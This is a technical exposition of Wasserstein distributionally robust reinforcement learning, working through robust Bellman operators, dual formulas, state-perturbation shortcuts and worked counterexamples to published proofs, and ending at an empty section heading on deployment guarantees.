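Let T be the operation that takes a function U and returns the right-hand side of the equation with U in place of V_R. Raising U never lowers TU, and adding a constant c to U adds γc to TU. So if U and W differ by at most m at every state, then U ≤ W + m gives TU ≤ TW + γm, and the same holds with U and W exchanged. Each application of T therefore multiplies the largest difference between two functions by at most γ, so the equation has exactly one bounded solution, and repeated application of T converges to it from any starting point. *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Wasserstein Constraint* (Hou, Pang and colleagues, 2020) uses the same argument for optimal policies. Convergence can be slow. With γ = 0.99, reducing an error of 100 to 0.1 can take 688 applications.

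The solution V_R is a lower bound on the policy's value under any permitted kernel P'. Let T' be the ordinary Bellman update for the same policy under P'. The minimum over a ball is no larger than the average under any one of its members, so V_R = TV_R ≤ T'V_R. Applying T' repeatedly preserves the inequality, and the right-hand side converges to V', the policy's value under P', so V_R ≤ V' at every state. The bound is tight because the minimising distributions, one from each ball, together form a permitted kernel under which the policy's value is V_R. Grand-Clément stresses that this one kernel is the worst for every starting state at once.

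The argument still holds if P' changes from step to step. The guarantee therefore also covers a joint that keeps wearing while the robot walks, as long as the dynamics at each step stay within δ of the training kernel.

More generally, any bounded function U with U ≤ TU is a valid lower bound, since applying T repeatedly can only raise it towards V_R. Starting from the lowest reward divided by 1 − γ therefore gives a valid guarantee after every round, even if the calculation stops early. Iterates that start from the training value V approach V_R from above, so one must subtract the remaining error to get a guarantee. The Lipschitz bound V − c, with c = γLδ/(1 − γ), also satisfies the condition because T(V − c) ≥ V − γLδ − γc = V − c, so the robust value never lies below it.

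### The price of moving probability

Each ball contains infinitely many distributions, but duality reduces the minimum to a search over a single number. Choosing a Q within δ amounts to choosing a plan that moves the probability at each next state s' to some new state x, with an average distance of at most δ. For any such plan and any λ ≥ 0,

E V(x) ≥ E[ V(x) + λd(x,s') ] − λδ,

because the average of d(x,s') is at most δ. Picking the x that minimises the bracket for each s' can only lower the right-hand side. What remains is an average over the training distribution, and it is a valid lower bound for every λ. A theorem of Blanchet and Murthy, which Hafsi and colleagues apply here, shows that the best λ closes the gap when V is continuous and the set of states is closed and bounded:

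inf E V(s') over Q in B(s,a) = sup over λ ≥ 0 of { E[ inf over x of V(x) + λd(x,s') ] − λδ }.

On the right-hand side, s' follows P(·|s,a). If the reward also depends on the next state, r(s,a,x) + γV(x) replaces V(x). *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this substitution for Wasserstein balls.

The multiplier λ is the penalty for moving one unit of probability one unit of distance. The adversary moves probability from s' to x only if the drop in value, V(s') − V(x), is at least the penalty λd(x,s'). If λ is too low, the adversary moves everything to bad states and exceeds the limit δ on total movement (probability times distance), and if λ is too high, nothing moves and δ goes unused. At the best λ, the total movement can equal δ exactly, and λ is then the rate at which the one-step worst-case value falls as δ grows.

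When λ equals the Lipschitz constant L of V, the penalty for moving probability is at least as large as the resulting drop in V. The dual then gives E V(s') − Lδ, which is the one-step Lipschitz bound. *Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026) gives this expression as the first-order value of the minimum over the ball. It is exact only if the steepest drop in V starts from states that already carry probability; otherwise, a smaller λ gives a tighter bound.

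The example of the robot that is either upright or fallen shows a second reason why L can be too high. The Lipschitz bound uses L = 100, the amount by which a fall reduces the value in the training environment. In the worst permitted environment, the robot is likely to fall soon anyway, so falling now reduces the value by only 50.3. Setting λ to 50.3 in γλδ/(1 − γ) gives the exact loss of 49.7, whereas setting it to L gives 99.

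### The reset example

Consider an environment on a line in which the next state is always 0, whatever the current state and action. The reward is 1 for |x| ≤ 0.5, falls linearly to 0 at |x| = 1 and stays 0 beyond that. Let γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1.

When the point starts at 0 in training, it earns 1 at every step, so V(0) = 10. If it starts at any other state x, only the first reward can differ, so V(x) = r(x) + 9. The steepest slope of V is 2, between 0.5 and 1, so the Lipschitz bound at 0 is 10 − 0.9 × 2 × 0.1/0.1 = 8.2.

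The adversary starts from a distribution with all its probability at 0, where the reward is flat. Moving all of it by 0.1 uses the whole budget and costs the policy nothing. Sending a small share to 1 costs one unit of reward per unit of distance, and no other destination does more damage for the same budget. The worst kernel therefore sends 10% of the probability to 1 and leaves 90% at 0. The average reward after the first step is then 0.9, so

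V_R(0) = 1 + 0.9 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9.1.

The dual gives the same result. Since V_R(0) = 9.1 and V_R(1) = 8.1, the loss in value from moving from 0 to 1 equals the transport penalty when the multiplier λ is 1. This λ gives the one-step worst case, 9.1 − 1 × 0.1 = 9.0. Other values of λ give valid but weaker bounds on this step, such as 8.55 for λ = 0.5 and 8.9 for λ = 2. Using λ = 2 at every step again gives 8.2. The Lipschitz bound doubles the true loss here because it uses the slope of the steep part of the reward and ignores the flat stretch that the probability has to cross to reach it.

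For any δ up to 1, the robust value at 0 is 10 − 9δ. Hou and colleagues give γλ as the rate at which the worst-case value changes with the radius, which would be 0.9 in this example. That is the effect of enlarging the ball for one step while the values of later states stay fixed. Enlarging it at every step multiplies the effect by 1/(1 − γ), which gives the correct rate of 9.

### How much a robust optimum gives up

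Neufeld and Sester (2024), in *Bounding the Difference Between the Values of Robust and Non-Robust Markov Decision Problems*, prove a bound that is linear in δ and does not depend on the number of dimensions of the state. They assume that the reward r(s,a,s') has Lipschitz constant L_r in all its arguments together, and that the true kernel has Lipschitz constant L_P in state and action with γL_P < 1. The true kernel must also lie within δ of a continuous reference kernel at every state and action. If the state space is unbounded and the distance is W1, the reward has to be bounded. Under these conditions, the best value achievable in the true environment exceeds the best achievable robust value by at most

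2(1 + γ)L_r δ / [(1 − γ)(1 − γL_P)].

The factor 2 appears because two kernels in the same ball can be 2δ apart, and it disappears if the true kernel is the reference kernel. In the reset example the actions make no difference, so every policy is optimal and the theorem applies directly. With L_r = 2 and L_P = 0, the theorem bounds the loss by 3.8, while the Lipschitz bound is 1.8 and the actual loss is 0.9. Most of the extra slack comes from allowing the reward to depend on the next state, which replaces a factor of γ with 1 + γ.

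In general, the two values in this theorem belong to different policies, one that is best for the true environment and one that has the best worst case. A robustly optimal policy achieves at least its robust value in the true environment, so the theorem implies that it falls short of the best policy there by no more than the bound. The theorem does not limit how much value a policy loses if it was trained without regard to robustness and is run unchanged after the dynamics change.

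*Robust Q-learning Algorithm for Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Uncertainty* (Neufeld and Sester, 2022) compares ordinary and robust policies in a betting game. The player sees how many of ten tossed coins came up heads and may bet $1 that the next toss of all ten will have more heads, or that it will have fewer. A tie loses the bet. The reference kernel assumes fair coins, and a kernel whose coins come up heads with probability p is at a distance of 10|p − 0.5| from it. The ordinary policy bets in every state except five heads, the policy trained with δ = 0.5 bets only after tosses with very few or very many heads, and the policy trained with δ = 2 never bets.

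| Profit over 100,000 rounds | Fair coins (distance 0) | p = 0.3 (distance 2) | p = 0.1 (distance 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy | $35,082 | −$1,567 | −$31,386 |
| Trained with δ = 0.5 | $9,920 | $16,491 | −$24,728 |
| Trained with δ = 2 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

At p = 0.3, only the policy trained with δ = 2 has a guarantee that covers the true coins. It earns nothing, because its ball also contains distributions much worse for a bettor than biased coins, and the policy is trained to protect against those too. The policy trained with δ = 0.5 does best at p = 0.3, although the true coins lie far outside its ball.

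### What rectangularity adds

Rectangularity adds to this pessimism because real changes in dynamics are usually connected across states. A worn joint, for example, alters the transitions in every posture, and the amount of wear determines all of these changes. The rectangular set lets the transitions in each posture change independently, so it includes combinations that no amount of wear could produce.

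Suppose a robot passes a gate at every step and earns 1 if it gets through cleanly. The gates alternate between two kinds. A push of δ to the left makes the robot miss the first kind, and a push of δ to the right makes it miss the second. With γ = 0.9, the value without wind is 10. A steady wind in one direction makes the robot miss every other gate, which leaves a value of at least 0.9/(1 − 0.81) = 4.74. The rectangular adversary pushes left before one gate and right before the next, which reduces the value to 0. In a similar example by Grand-Clément, one unknown parameter governs the transitions from two states, and its worst setting for one state is its best for the other.

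The rectangular value is still a valid lower bound for a steady wind, because the larger set includes every steady wind within δ. Restricting the set to connected changes would give a tighter bound, but computing it can be intractable. Grand-Clément presents a proof that evaluating a single policy over a general set of kernels is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known efficient method. In the proof, the reward is 1 in the starting state and 0 elsewhere, so the adversary minimizes the value by staying away from the starting state for as long as possible. The states are connected by a constraint that the probabilities of moving into each state must add up to 1. With n states, the value can be as low as 1/(1 − γ^n) only if some route visits every state once before returning, and deciding whether such a route exists is a classic hard problem.

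Researchers have looked for sets between these extremes. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) describes two, both of which allow efficient evaluation. Under s-rectangularity, the adversary chooses separately for each state but not for each action. Under r-rectangularity, a small number of shared factors determine all the transitions. For a policy that always takes the same action in a given state, s-rectangularity helps little, since the adversary can use the state's whole budget on that action. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) shows that the general hardness result does not apply when a single norm limits the change in all the transition probabilities together, and proposes an efficient method for that case. But such a norm ignores how far apart the states are, so it does not replace a Wasserstein ball.

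### Perturbing the noise instead of the kernel

Some of the pessimism arises because a Wasserstein ball lets probability move in any direction, including directions in which the physics cannot move the robot. *Lipschitz Regularity in Wasserstein Robust Stochastic Optimal Control* (Wang and Blanchet, 2026) compares this kernel-robust model with a noise-robust one, in which the next state is f(s,a,w), where f is known and w is random noise. The adversary in the noise-robust model may change the distribution of w by a Wasserstein distance of at most δ.

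Suppose a cart's next position is its position plus 0.1 times its velocity, and its next velocity is its velocity plus a random gust w. A noise adversary can make the gusts stronger but can't move the cart sideways through a wall in a single step, whereas a kernel adversary with the same δ can do so with a small probability. The next-state distributions that the noise adversary can produce usually do not form a ball in any distance, but if f changes by at most L_w per unit of noise, they all lie within the kernel ball of radius L_w δ. The kernel-robust value for that radius is therefore also a lower bound for the noise-robust model.

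The noise model also suits the worn joint if w is the joint's health, which was 1 in training. A health of 0.6 is then at a distance of 0.4 in every posture, whereas the kernel radius has to cover the largest command the robot could give. The adversary can still vary w from state to state, and the ball of radius 0.4 also includes a 40% chance of complete failure (w = 0) at each step.

If the policy chooses actions at random, a noise adversary that sees the chosen action first can fit the noise to it, so the policy's value is the same as or lower than it would be if the adversary couldn't see the action. Wang and Blanchet give a separate equation for each case.

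The choice of distance can exclude some impossible moves from a kernel ball. In their robust Q-learning paper, Neufeld and Sester consider states that store past observations, which the dynamics cannot rewrite, and assign an infinite transport cost to any move that would alter those observations. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) mentions geodesic distance for navigation, which measures the length of the path around an obstacle. With either choice, δ no longer allows jumps through walls, but it also no longer covers errors in where the simulator places a wall.

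### Why the robust value is smoother

The solution to the robust Bellman equation is often smoother than the training value, even though the equation does not assume a smooth value function. Wang and Blanchet start from an example much like the drifting point, where the reward and dynamics are Lipschitz but the value is infinitely steep. They prove that for every δ > 0 the optimal robust value is locally Lipschitz, with a constant that grows no faster than 1/δ as δ shrinks.

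The proof compares the balls at two nearby states x and y. The centres of the balls are at most ρ = L_P d(x,y) apart, so the ball of radius δ at x lies inside the ball of radius δ + ρ at y. Enlarging a ball by ρ lowers its worst case by at most λρ, where λ is the best price for radius δ. With rewards between 0 and 1, the total charge λδ cannot exceed the discounted future value, which is at most γ/(1 − γ). That limits λ, and the Lipschitz constant of the robust value is then at most

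L_r + γL_P/((1 − γ)δ).

The theorem concerns optimal values, but it also covers a fixed deterministic policy, which is the special case where each state has only one action. L_r and L_P are then measured for the closed loop.

This lets anyone who computes V_R on a grid limit the error between grid points, provided the grid is fine compared with δ. For the drifting point with δ = 0.001, the formula gives a constant of about 10,800, so the grid would have to be very fine. The Lipschitz bound is still no use for the drifting point, because it needs the slope of V, which remains infinite. Even if it could use a constant proportional to 1/δ, that constant would cancel the δ it multiplies.

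By contrast, a KL ball around a deterministic training kernel contains only that kernel, so the adversary cannot change the dynamics. In the reset example, the value would stay at 10 for a KL ball of any radius. Neufeld and Sester note that, in practice, a KL ball around recorded data contains only distributions over outcomes already recorded, which is an advantage only if the record is known to be complete.

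### Computing the worst kernel

With finitely many states, finding the worst distribution in a ball directly means solving a linear program over transport plans, and each round of the robust Bellman equation requires one for every state and action. Solving the dual takes less computation. Its objective is concave in λ, so a simple search finds the best λ, and Hafsi and colleagues show that the search can stop at a finite upper limit. For a given λ, the table of inf over x of V(x) + λd(x,s') is the same for every state and action, and filling it takes about a million comparisons with 1,000 states. The robust Q-learning algorithm of Neufeld and Sester runs a numerical solver for λ at each of its 50,000 updates.

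*Fast Bellman Updates for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust MDPs* (Yu, Dai and colleagues, 2023) reduces the computation per update to slightly more than linear in the number of states and linear in the number of actions. But it uses a different ball, which contains probability distributions over whole kernels. The distance between two kernels is the difference in their probabilities, ignoring the distance between states.

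A walking robot's state has too many dimensions for a table, so the infimum over x becomes a search through a continuous space, usually with a neural network in place of V. A poor choice of λ lowers the result but leaves it a valid lower bound, whereas a search that misses the worst x can raise the result above the robust value. Gradient descent on the network's output is not guaranteed to find the worst x, so it gives an estimate of the robust value, not a lower bound.

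## Replacing perturbed kernels by perturbed next states

The worst kernel may move a small share of the probability a long way, so a search for it has to consider every state as a possible destination. Several practical algorithms search only near each next state s', replacing it with the worst state in the state-perturbation set U_ε(s'). This takes much less computation, but the resulting value can be higher than the robust value, in which case it is not a valid lower bound for the Wasserstein ball.

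### The state-perturbation operator

For a fixed policy, the replacement gives a new Bellman update T_ε. Applied to a function F of the state, it returns

T_εF(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) [ r(s,a) + γ E inf over x in U_ε(s') of F(x) ], where s' follows P(·|s,a).

The state-perturbation value V_ε is the solution of V_ε = T_εV_ε. Taking the lowest value within U_ε(s') never increases the largest difference between two functions, so T_ε is a contraction for the same reason as the robust Bellman update. V_ε is therefore the only bounded solution, and repeated updates converge to it. When ε = 0, V_ε is the ordinary value V.

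Kuang, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Robust Policy against Disturbance in Transition Dynamics via State-Conservative Policy Optimization*, call this the state-conservative Bellman operator. (Their printed proof of the contraction drops the factor γ in its last lines, but restoring it completes the argument.) They use it because training a policy against changes in mass or friction requires someone to decide in advance which parameters may vary and by how much, and requires a simulator that allows those changes. Some disturbances, such as wear and aerodynamic effects, may be too hard to simulate. But any change in the dynamics affects the policy through the next states, which an algorithm can perturb in its calculations. It records an ordinary transition from s to s' and updates the value of s using the worst value near s', so the robot never has to visit the perturbed state.

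This replacement can greatly reduce computation. *MICRO* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) uses it in offline reinforcement learning, where an algorithm learns from a fixed dataset without further trials. Across three simulated robots, training took 47,650 seconds on average with MICRO and 127,933 seconds with RAMBO, an earlier algorithm that keeps retraining a model of the dynamics to make it worse for the policy. MICRO saves part of this time through a further shortcut, taking the lowest value among the next states that several learned models predict instead of searching all of U_ε(s'). Because these predictions may miss the worst state, MICRO multiplies the resulting penalty by an adjustable coefficient.

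### Which kernels the operator covers

The operator computes an exact worst case, but over a ball in the maximum-displacement distance W∞ instead of W1. Suppose an adversary may pick any next-state distribution within W∞ distance ε of P(·|s,a). Some transport plan then turns P(·|s,a) into this distribution without moving any probability farther than ε. The probability at each s' stays in U_ε(s'), so it contributes at least the lowest value in that set. The adversary can reach this minimum, or come arbitrarily close to it, by sending every s' to the worst state in its set. V_ε is therefore the lowest value that the policy can have under any kernel within W∞ distance ε of the training kernel at every state and action.

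Since W1 never exceeds W∞, every kernel within δ in W∞ is also within δ in W1. The reverse is false, so the adversary has more kernels to choose from in the W1 ball. With ε = δ, the state-perturbation value is therefore at least the robust value and may exceed it.

In the reset example, V_ε exceeds the worst-case value over the W1 ball. The next state in training is always 0, the reward is 1 up to a distance of 0.5 from 0, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1. Moving the next state by at most ε = 0.1 keeps the reward at 1, so V_ε(0) = 10. But the worst kernel in the W1 ball sends 10% of the probability to state 1, which lowers the value to 9.1. The value of 10 is therefore 0.9 too high to be a guarantee for the W1 ball.

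The gap is wider for the robot whose two states, upright and fallen, are a distance 1 apart. When ε is below 1, the set around the upright state contains only that state, so the state-perturbation value is 100. At ε = 1 the adversary can knock the robot over at every step, and the value drops to 1. The robust value for δ = 0.01 is 50.3, and no ε gives that value.

V_ε is still a valid lower bound for some changes. If the simulator and the real machine are both deterministic, each next-state distribution is a single point, and W1 and W∞ both equal the distance between the two points. V_δ is therefore a valid lower bound for a steadily worn joint in a deterministic simulator. The same holds if both environments add the same random noise to next states that differ by at most δ, because a transport plan can pair outcomes with equal noise. A motor that cuts out at one step in a hundred fits neither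 case, because that step may put the robot far from where it would otherwise have been.

### When convexity closes the gap

Kuang and colleagues derive their operator from the dual formula for the W1 ball, which contains a single multiplier λ. They write the formula for one recorded next state and assume that both the value and the distance are convex functions of the perturbed state. A convex function's value at an average of points is never more than the average of its values at those points. Standard convex duality then turns the formula into the minimum over U_ε(s').

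The assumption is easy to interpret when the training kernel is deterministic and distance is given by a norm. The adversary may spread the probability at the next state s' over other states, provided the average distance moved is at most δ. The average destination is then also within δ of s'. If the value is convex, moving all the probability to the average destination lowers the expected value at least as much as spreading it out, so rare long jumps give the adversary no advantage. If V_δ itself is convex in such an environment, it equals the robust value.

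Convexity is hard to justify for a robot. Kuang and colleagues say that it can hold over a finite horizon when rewards, transitions and policy are linear and deterministic, but that it need not hold in general. The value of a walking policy is typically highest around a good posture and falls away from it, so it is not convex. The reset example has the same shape.

When the training dynamics are random, a convex value function isn't enough to justify replacing perturbed kernels by perturbed next states. Let V(x) = max(0, x), which is convex, and let the next state be 5 or −5 with equal probability, so the average value is 2.5. If each next state may move by at most 0.1, the adversary can lower the average value by only 0.05, by moving 5 to 4.9, because V is flat near −5. If only the average movement is limited to 0.1, the adversary can leave −5 unchanged and move 5 by 0.2, to 4.8, which lowers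 the average value by 0.1.

Kuang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the equivalence can fail in a stochastic environment, because a distribution close to a single point in Wasserstein distance can still put a small probability on distant points. They also say that the equivalence holds in deterministic environments, but without convexity this is true only if the perturbed kernel is deterministic too. In the reset example, the training kernel is deterministic but the harmful kernel is not.

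### The proof of Proposition 4.2

In Proposition 4.2 of their paper on learning from two datasets, Qiao and colleagues claim that the worst average over a W1 ball of radius ε exactly equals the average of the worst values in the sets U_ε(s'). They make no assumption about convexity or about randomness in the dynamics. Their V is the highest value among the actions in the data, whereas a fixed policy would average over its own actions, but this difference does not affect the argument. Both counterexamples above contradict the proposition.

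The proof correctly derives the usual dual formula for the W1 ball, but its last step wrongly identifies that formula as the dual of the problem with a separate limit d(x,s') ≤ ε on every next state. That problem needs a multiplier for every next state. The formula's single λ penalizes only the average distance moved, so one next state can move far while the others stay put.

Writing h(λ,s') for the infimum over x of V(x) + λ(d(x,s') − ε), the correct relation is

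sup over λ of E h(λ,s') ≤ E [ sup over λ of h(λ,s') ] ≤ E [ inf over x in U_ε(s') of V(x) ].

The expression on the left is the worst average over the W1 ball, and the one on the right is what the state-perturbation operator uses. In the middle, each next state has its own multiplier. The first inequality holds because choosing λ separately for each next state can only raise the result. The second holds because λ(d(x,s') − ε) is never positive for a state x inside U_ε(s'). Convexity makes the second an equality but does nothing for the first. Each counterexample breaks a different one:

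| Example with ε = 0.1 | One multiplier (W1 ball) | A multiplier for each next state | Worst state in each U_ε(s') |
|---|---|---|---|
| V(x) = max(0, x), next state 5 or −5 | 2.40 | 2.45 | 2.45 |
| Reset example, using the training value | 9.9 | 9.9 | 10 |

The version that Qiao and colleagues published at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations states the same proposition, and the proof in its appendix ends with the faulty step. The appendix also gives the simple form of Proposition 4.2 as a reason for choosing a Wasserstein ball over other sets of kernels. In 2023, Liu and colleagues had also reduced the dual formula to a minimum under a limit on distance, without assuming convexity or repeating the earlier warning about stochastic environments.

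Replacing W1 with W∞ in the definition of the ball makes the proposition true. This change does not affect the operator or its contraction property, but any guarantee that relies on the proposition then covers fewer kernels.

### Approximating the worst nearby state

Searching U_ε(s') by gradient descent for every recorded transition would still be slow. Kuang and colleagues measure distance by the largest change in any coordinate (the ∞-norm), so each coordinate of the state can move by up to ε independently of the others. They then replace V near s' with its tangent. The worst move on the tangent shifts every coordinate by the full ε in the direction that lowers the value, and each coordinate contributes a loss of ε times the absolute value of its partial derivative. Adding these losses gives

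inf over x in U_ε(s') of V(x) ≈ V(s') − ε‖∇V(s')‖₁,

where the 1-norm ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. Computing this penalty added about 32% to the training time.

The approximation needs a small ε. Kuang and colleagues rescale each coordinate by its standard deviation and set ε = 0.005, so no coordinate moves by more than half a percent of its standard deviation. They chose this value because it performed best on one simulated robot, then used it for all the others. They also plotted a trained network's output around a randomly chosen state and found it close to linear at this scale.

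The gradient penalty is at least as large as the true loss where V is convex, because the tangent lies below V, but it is too small where V curves downwards, because the tangent lies above V. At a peak the gradient is zero, so the penalty is zero for every ε. In the reset example with ε = 0.8, the gradient formula gives a value of 10 at 0, but the state-perturbation value there is 4.6, because the adversary can push every next state to a point where the reward is only 0.4.

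*Revisiting Domain Randomization via Relaxed State-Adversarial Policy Optimization* (Lien, Hsieh and Wang, 2023) uses the gradient only to choose a direction. It shifts each coordinate of the next state by ε against the sign of its partial derivative and evaluates the network at the resulting state. This avoids the error of the linear estimate, but the chosen state may not be the worst one in the set, so the result may be too high but never too low. In the reset example, the gradient gives no direction, so the next state stays at 0.

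### Limiting the average movement

A method can also perturb next states while limiting how far they move on average, as W1 does. Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees*, look for a function g that sends each next state s' to a new state g(s') and minimises the average of V(g(s')), subject to a limit δ on the average of d(s', g(s')). In the example with next states 5 and −5, g can leave −5 where it is and move 5 to 4.8, which gives the correct drop of 0.1. Their main theorem is that this minimum equals the worst case over the whole transport ball, if V is sufficiently regular and optimal transport plans exist.

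But a function sends each state to one place, so g cannot split the probability at a single point. In the reset example all the probability starts at 0, and g has to move all of it or none. The limit on the average distance then becomes a limit of 0.1 on the only next state, and the method gives 10 instead of 9.1. The proof picks a minimiser of V(x) + λd(x,s') for each s' and wrongly assumes that the resulting map meets the limit on the average distance exactly. When V is the robust value, the best λ in this example is 1, and x = 0 and x = 1 are equally good for the adversary. Moving everything to 1 gives an average distance of ten times the limit, and moving nothing gives an average distance of 0. The optimal plan moves some of the probability to 1 and leaves the rest at 0.

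The difficulty disappears if the training dynamics contain continuous noise, so that no single next state has positive probability. A function can then map a tenth of the next states near 0 to state 1 and leave the rest unchanged. Queeney and colleagues tested their method on five simulated tasks that they describe as having deterministic dynamics, where a function may be unable to produce the worst kernel.

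The implementation also changes the set of perturbations in other ways. A small neural network computes g by changing each coordinate of a step by some percentage. If the robot moves forward by 10 cm in training, a 2% perturbation changes that to between 9.8 and 10.2 cm, but a coordinate that doesn't change in training can't change under the perturbation either. The algorithm limits the average change over all recorded transitions, so small changes in some states allow large ones in others. It then clips the network's output at twice the nominal size, which is 4% in the experiments. The clipping limits the change to every next state, much like U_ε(s'), and rules out the rare long jumps that the average limit would allow.

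### Mixing normal and perturbed transitions

Always assuming the worst nearby state can make training too pessimistic. Lien and colleagues illustrate this with a grid in which an agent should find the shortest path to a goal while avoiding a trap. Each update uses the value of the worst neighbouring cell, so the high value of the goal never spreads to the cells around it. After 12 rounds of training, the agent heads for the trap. Using a smaller ε doesn't help there, because the smallest possible move on a grid is one cell.

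They therefore mix the training kernel P with a kernel P_ε that moves every next state to its worst neighbour:

P_α = αP + (1 − α)P_ε, where α lies between 0 and 1.

*Relaxed Transition Kernels can Cure Underestimation in Adversarial Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) applies this relaxed state-adversarial kernel to learning from fixed datasets. As in the earlier method, the kernel interpolates between the normal and the adversarial dynamics.

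The mixture can represent the rare long jumps that V_δ leaves out. It moves only a share 1 − α of the probability, each part by at most ε, so its W1 distance from the training kernel is at most (1 − α)ε. With α = 0.9 and ε = 1, it moves 10% of the probability in the reset example a distance of 1, and its value equals the robust value, 9.1. With α = 0.99 and ε = 1, it gives the upright robot a 1% chance of falling at each step, and its value again equals the robust value, 50.3.

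These matches depend on choosing α and ε well. For any pair with (1 − α)ε ≤ δ, the mixture is only one of the permitted kernels, so its value is an upper bound on the robust value. Trying many pairs can therefore show that a policy is fragile but not that it is safe. P_ε may not be the worst kernel within its own W∞ ball, because it is formally defined by ranking neighbours by their value in the training environment, where no later perturbations occur. Lien and colleagues prove lower bounds on the policy's return under P_ε in terms of its average return over milder kernels, but those bounds do not extend to the W1 ball.

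### A valid link between the two radii

The state-perturbation value can still provide a guarantee for the W1 ball if ε is larger than δ and a correction accounts for moves farther than ε. Under the optimal transport plan from P(·|s,a) to P'(·|s,a), the average distance moved is at most δ. By Markov's inequality, at most a fraction δ/ε of the probability then moves farther than ε.

The rest of the probability stays inside the sets U_ε(s'), where V_ε is at least the minimum that the operator already uses. Let span(V_ε) be the highest value of V_ε at any state minus the lowest. Each unit of probability that moves farther than ε can cost at most this much on top, so the extra one-step loss is at most (δ/ε)·span(V_ε). Adding up the discounted losses as in the Lipschitz bound gives

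V' ≥ V_ε − γ(δ/ε)·span(V_ε)/(1 − γ) at every state.

The bound does not require a Lipschitz constant or convexity. It holds for every kernel within δ, so it is also a lower bound on the robust value. The computed V_ε has to be exact or too low, because an approximate search that misses the worst neighbour makes the bound too high.

A larger ε reduces the correction but also lowers V_ε. In the reset example with δ = 0.1, the span is 1 for every ε, and the bounds at state 0 are as follows:

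| ε | V_ε(0) | Correction | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 10 | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1.8 | 8.2 |
| 0.6 | 8.2 | 1.5 | 6.7 |
| 0.8 | 4.6 | 1.1 | 3.5 |

The best choice is ε = 0.5, the width of the flat part of the reward on each side of 0. It gives a bound of 8.2, compared with a robust value of 9.1. The Lipschitz bound is also 8.2, because both bounds correspond to the multiplier λ = 2 in the dual formula. Setting λ = span(V_ε)/ε in that formula gives a bound at least as good as the one from Markov's inequality, and here span(V_ε)/ε = 1/0.5 = 2.

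The correction is large when γ is close to 1. At γ = 0.99, it is smaller than the span only if ε is more than 99 times δ. If ε is 0.005, the radius that Kuang and colleagues use, δ would have to be below about 0.00005 in the same rescaled units.

A stricter limit on the dynamics gives a higher guarantee. If δ limits the second-order Wasserstein distance W2, the square root of the average squared distance moved, then the share of probability that moves farther than ε is at most (δ/ε)². With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.5, the guarantee in the reset example rises from 8.2 to 9.64.

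For a deterministic training kernel, there is also a sharper version of the W1 bound. Let p = δ/ε, with ε at least δ, and solve

F(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) [ r(s,a) + γ(1 − p) inf over x in U_ε(s') of F(x) + γp min F ],

where min F is the lowest value of F at any state. At each step this equation sends a share p of the probability to the worst state anywhere and the rest to the worst state nearby. No permitted kernel can do more damage in a single step, so F is a valid lower bound on the robust value. The simpler correction charges for a long jump at every step, even if an earlier jump has already put the policy in the worst state. For the upright robot with δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.99, the simpler bound gives 0. The sharper one gives 50, just below the robust value of 50.3.

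## Support coverage and the claimed deployment guarantee

The bounds so far assume a training kernel that someone can simulate or compute with. Engineers often have only a long log from a simulator and a short log from the real machine, with no chance to run further trials. Qiao and colleagues apply the state-perturbation operator to this problem. They claim that the value learned from the two logs remains a lower bound on the policy's value after the real machine's dynamics change, if the state-perturbation sets contain everything the real machine might do.

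### Two datasets and one pessimistic update

The setting has three transition kernels, which share the same states, actions, rewards and discount factor. The source kernel P_src generated the larger dataset, and the target kernel P_tar generated the smaller one. The perturbed kernel P' describes the target environment after a change such as a worn joint. In the paper's experiments, each source dataset holds about a million transitions, and each target dataset is a 10% sample of a standard dataset.

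Pooling the logs and learning as usual can produce value estimates that are too high. If the simulated motors are stronger than the real ones, the robot in the source log recovers from stumbles that would make the real robot fall, and the learned policy relies on those recoveries.

Let Q(s,a) be the value of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Let V(s) be the highest Q(s,a) among the actions that the data contain for s, so that the policy never relies on an action nobody has tried there. A target transition from s to s' moves Q(s,a) towards r + γV(s'), as in ordinary learning. A source transition moves it towards

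r + γ inf over x in U_ε(s') of V(x).

Qiao and colleagues say they are pessimistic only about source transitions because target transitions are scarce and must be used without pessimism for the policy to do well in the unperturbed target. They also argue that their propositions make further pessimism unnecessary.

### The coverage condition

The support of a distribution is the smallest closed set that carries all of its probability, or roughly the set of possible outcomes. The coverage condition requires that, for every source transition (s, a, s'_src) in the data,

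support of P_tar(·|s,a) ⊆ U_ε(s'_src).

If an action put the source robot's foot at some position, the same action from the same state must put the target robot's foot within ε of that position, regardless of the noise.

Under this condition, Proposition 4.4 states that for every state and action in the source data,

Q*(s,a) − 2γεK/(1 − γ) ≤ Q̂(s,a) ≤ Q*(s,a).

Q̂ is the learned function, and K is its Lipschitz constant in the state. Q* is the highest value any policy can achieve in the target using only recorded actions.

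The upper limit holds because U_ε(s'_src) contains every next state the target can produce, so the worst state in the set is no better than their average. For the lower limit, the worst state in the set and the best state the target can produce both lie within ε of s'_src. They are at most 2ε apart, so their values should differ by at most 2εK, and the discounted sum of these differences gives the stated gap.

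V is a maximum over the actions in the data at each state, and these actions can differ between states. The proof of the lower bound uses the action that is best at one state to evaluate both, but the data may not contain that action at the other state. For example, suppose one action is worth 100 everywhere and another is worth 20 everywhere, so that K = 0. If the data contain both actions at one state and only the worse one at its neighbour, V drops by 80 between the two states. The lower bound therefore requires V itself to have Lipschitz constant K.

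Even then, a valid lower bound can be almost uninformative. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, no value exceeds 100. If K = 10 and ε = 0.05, the permitted gap is 2 × 0.99 × 0.05 × 10/0.01 = 99, so a policy that could earn 100 in the target may receive a learned value of 1.

### The deployment guarantee and its proof

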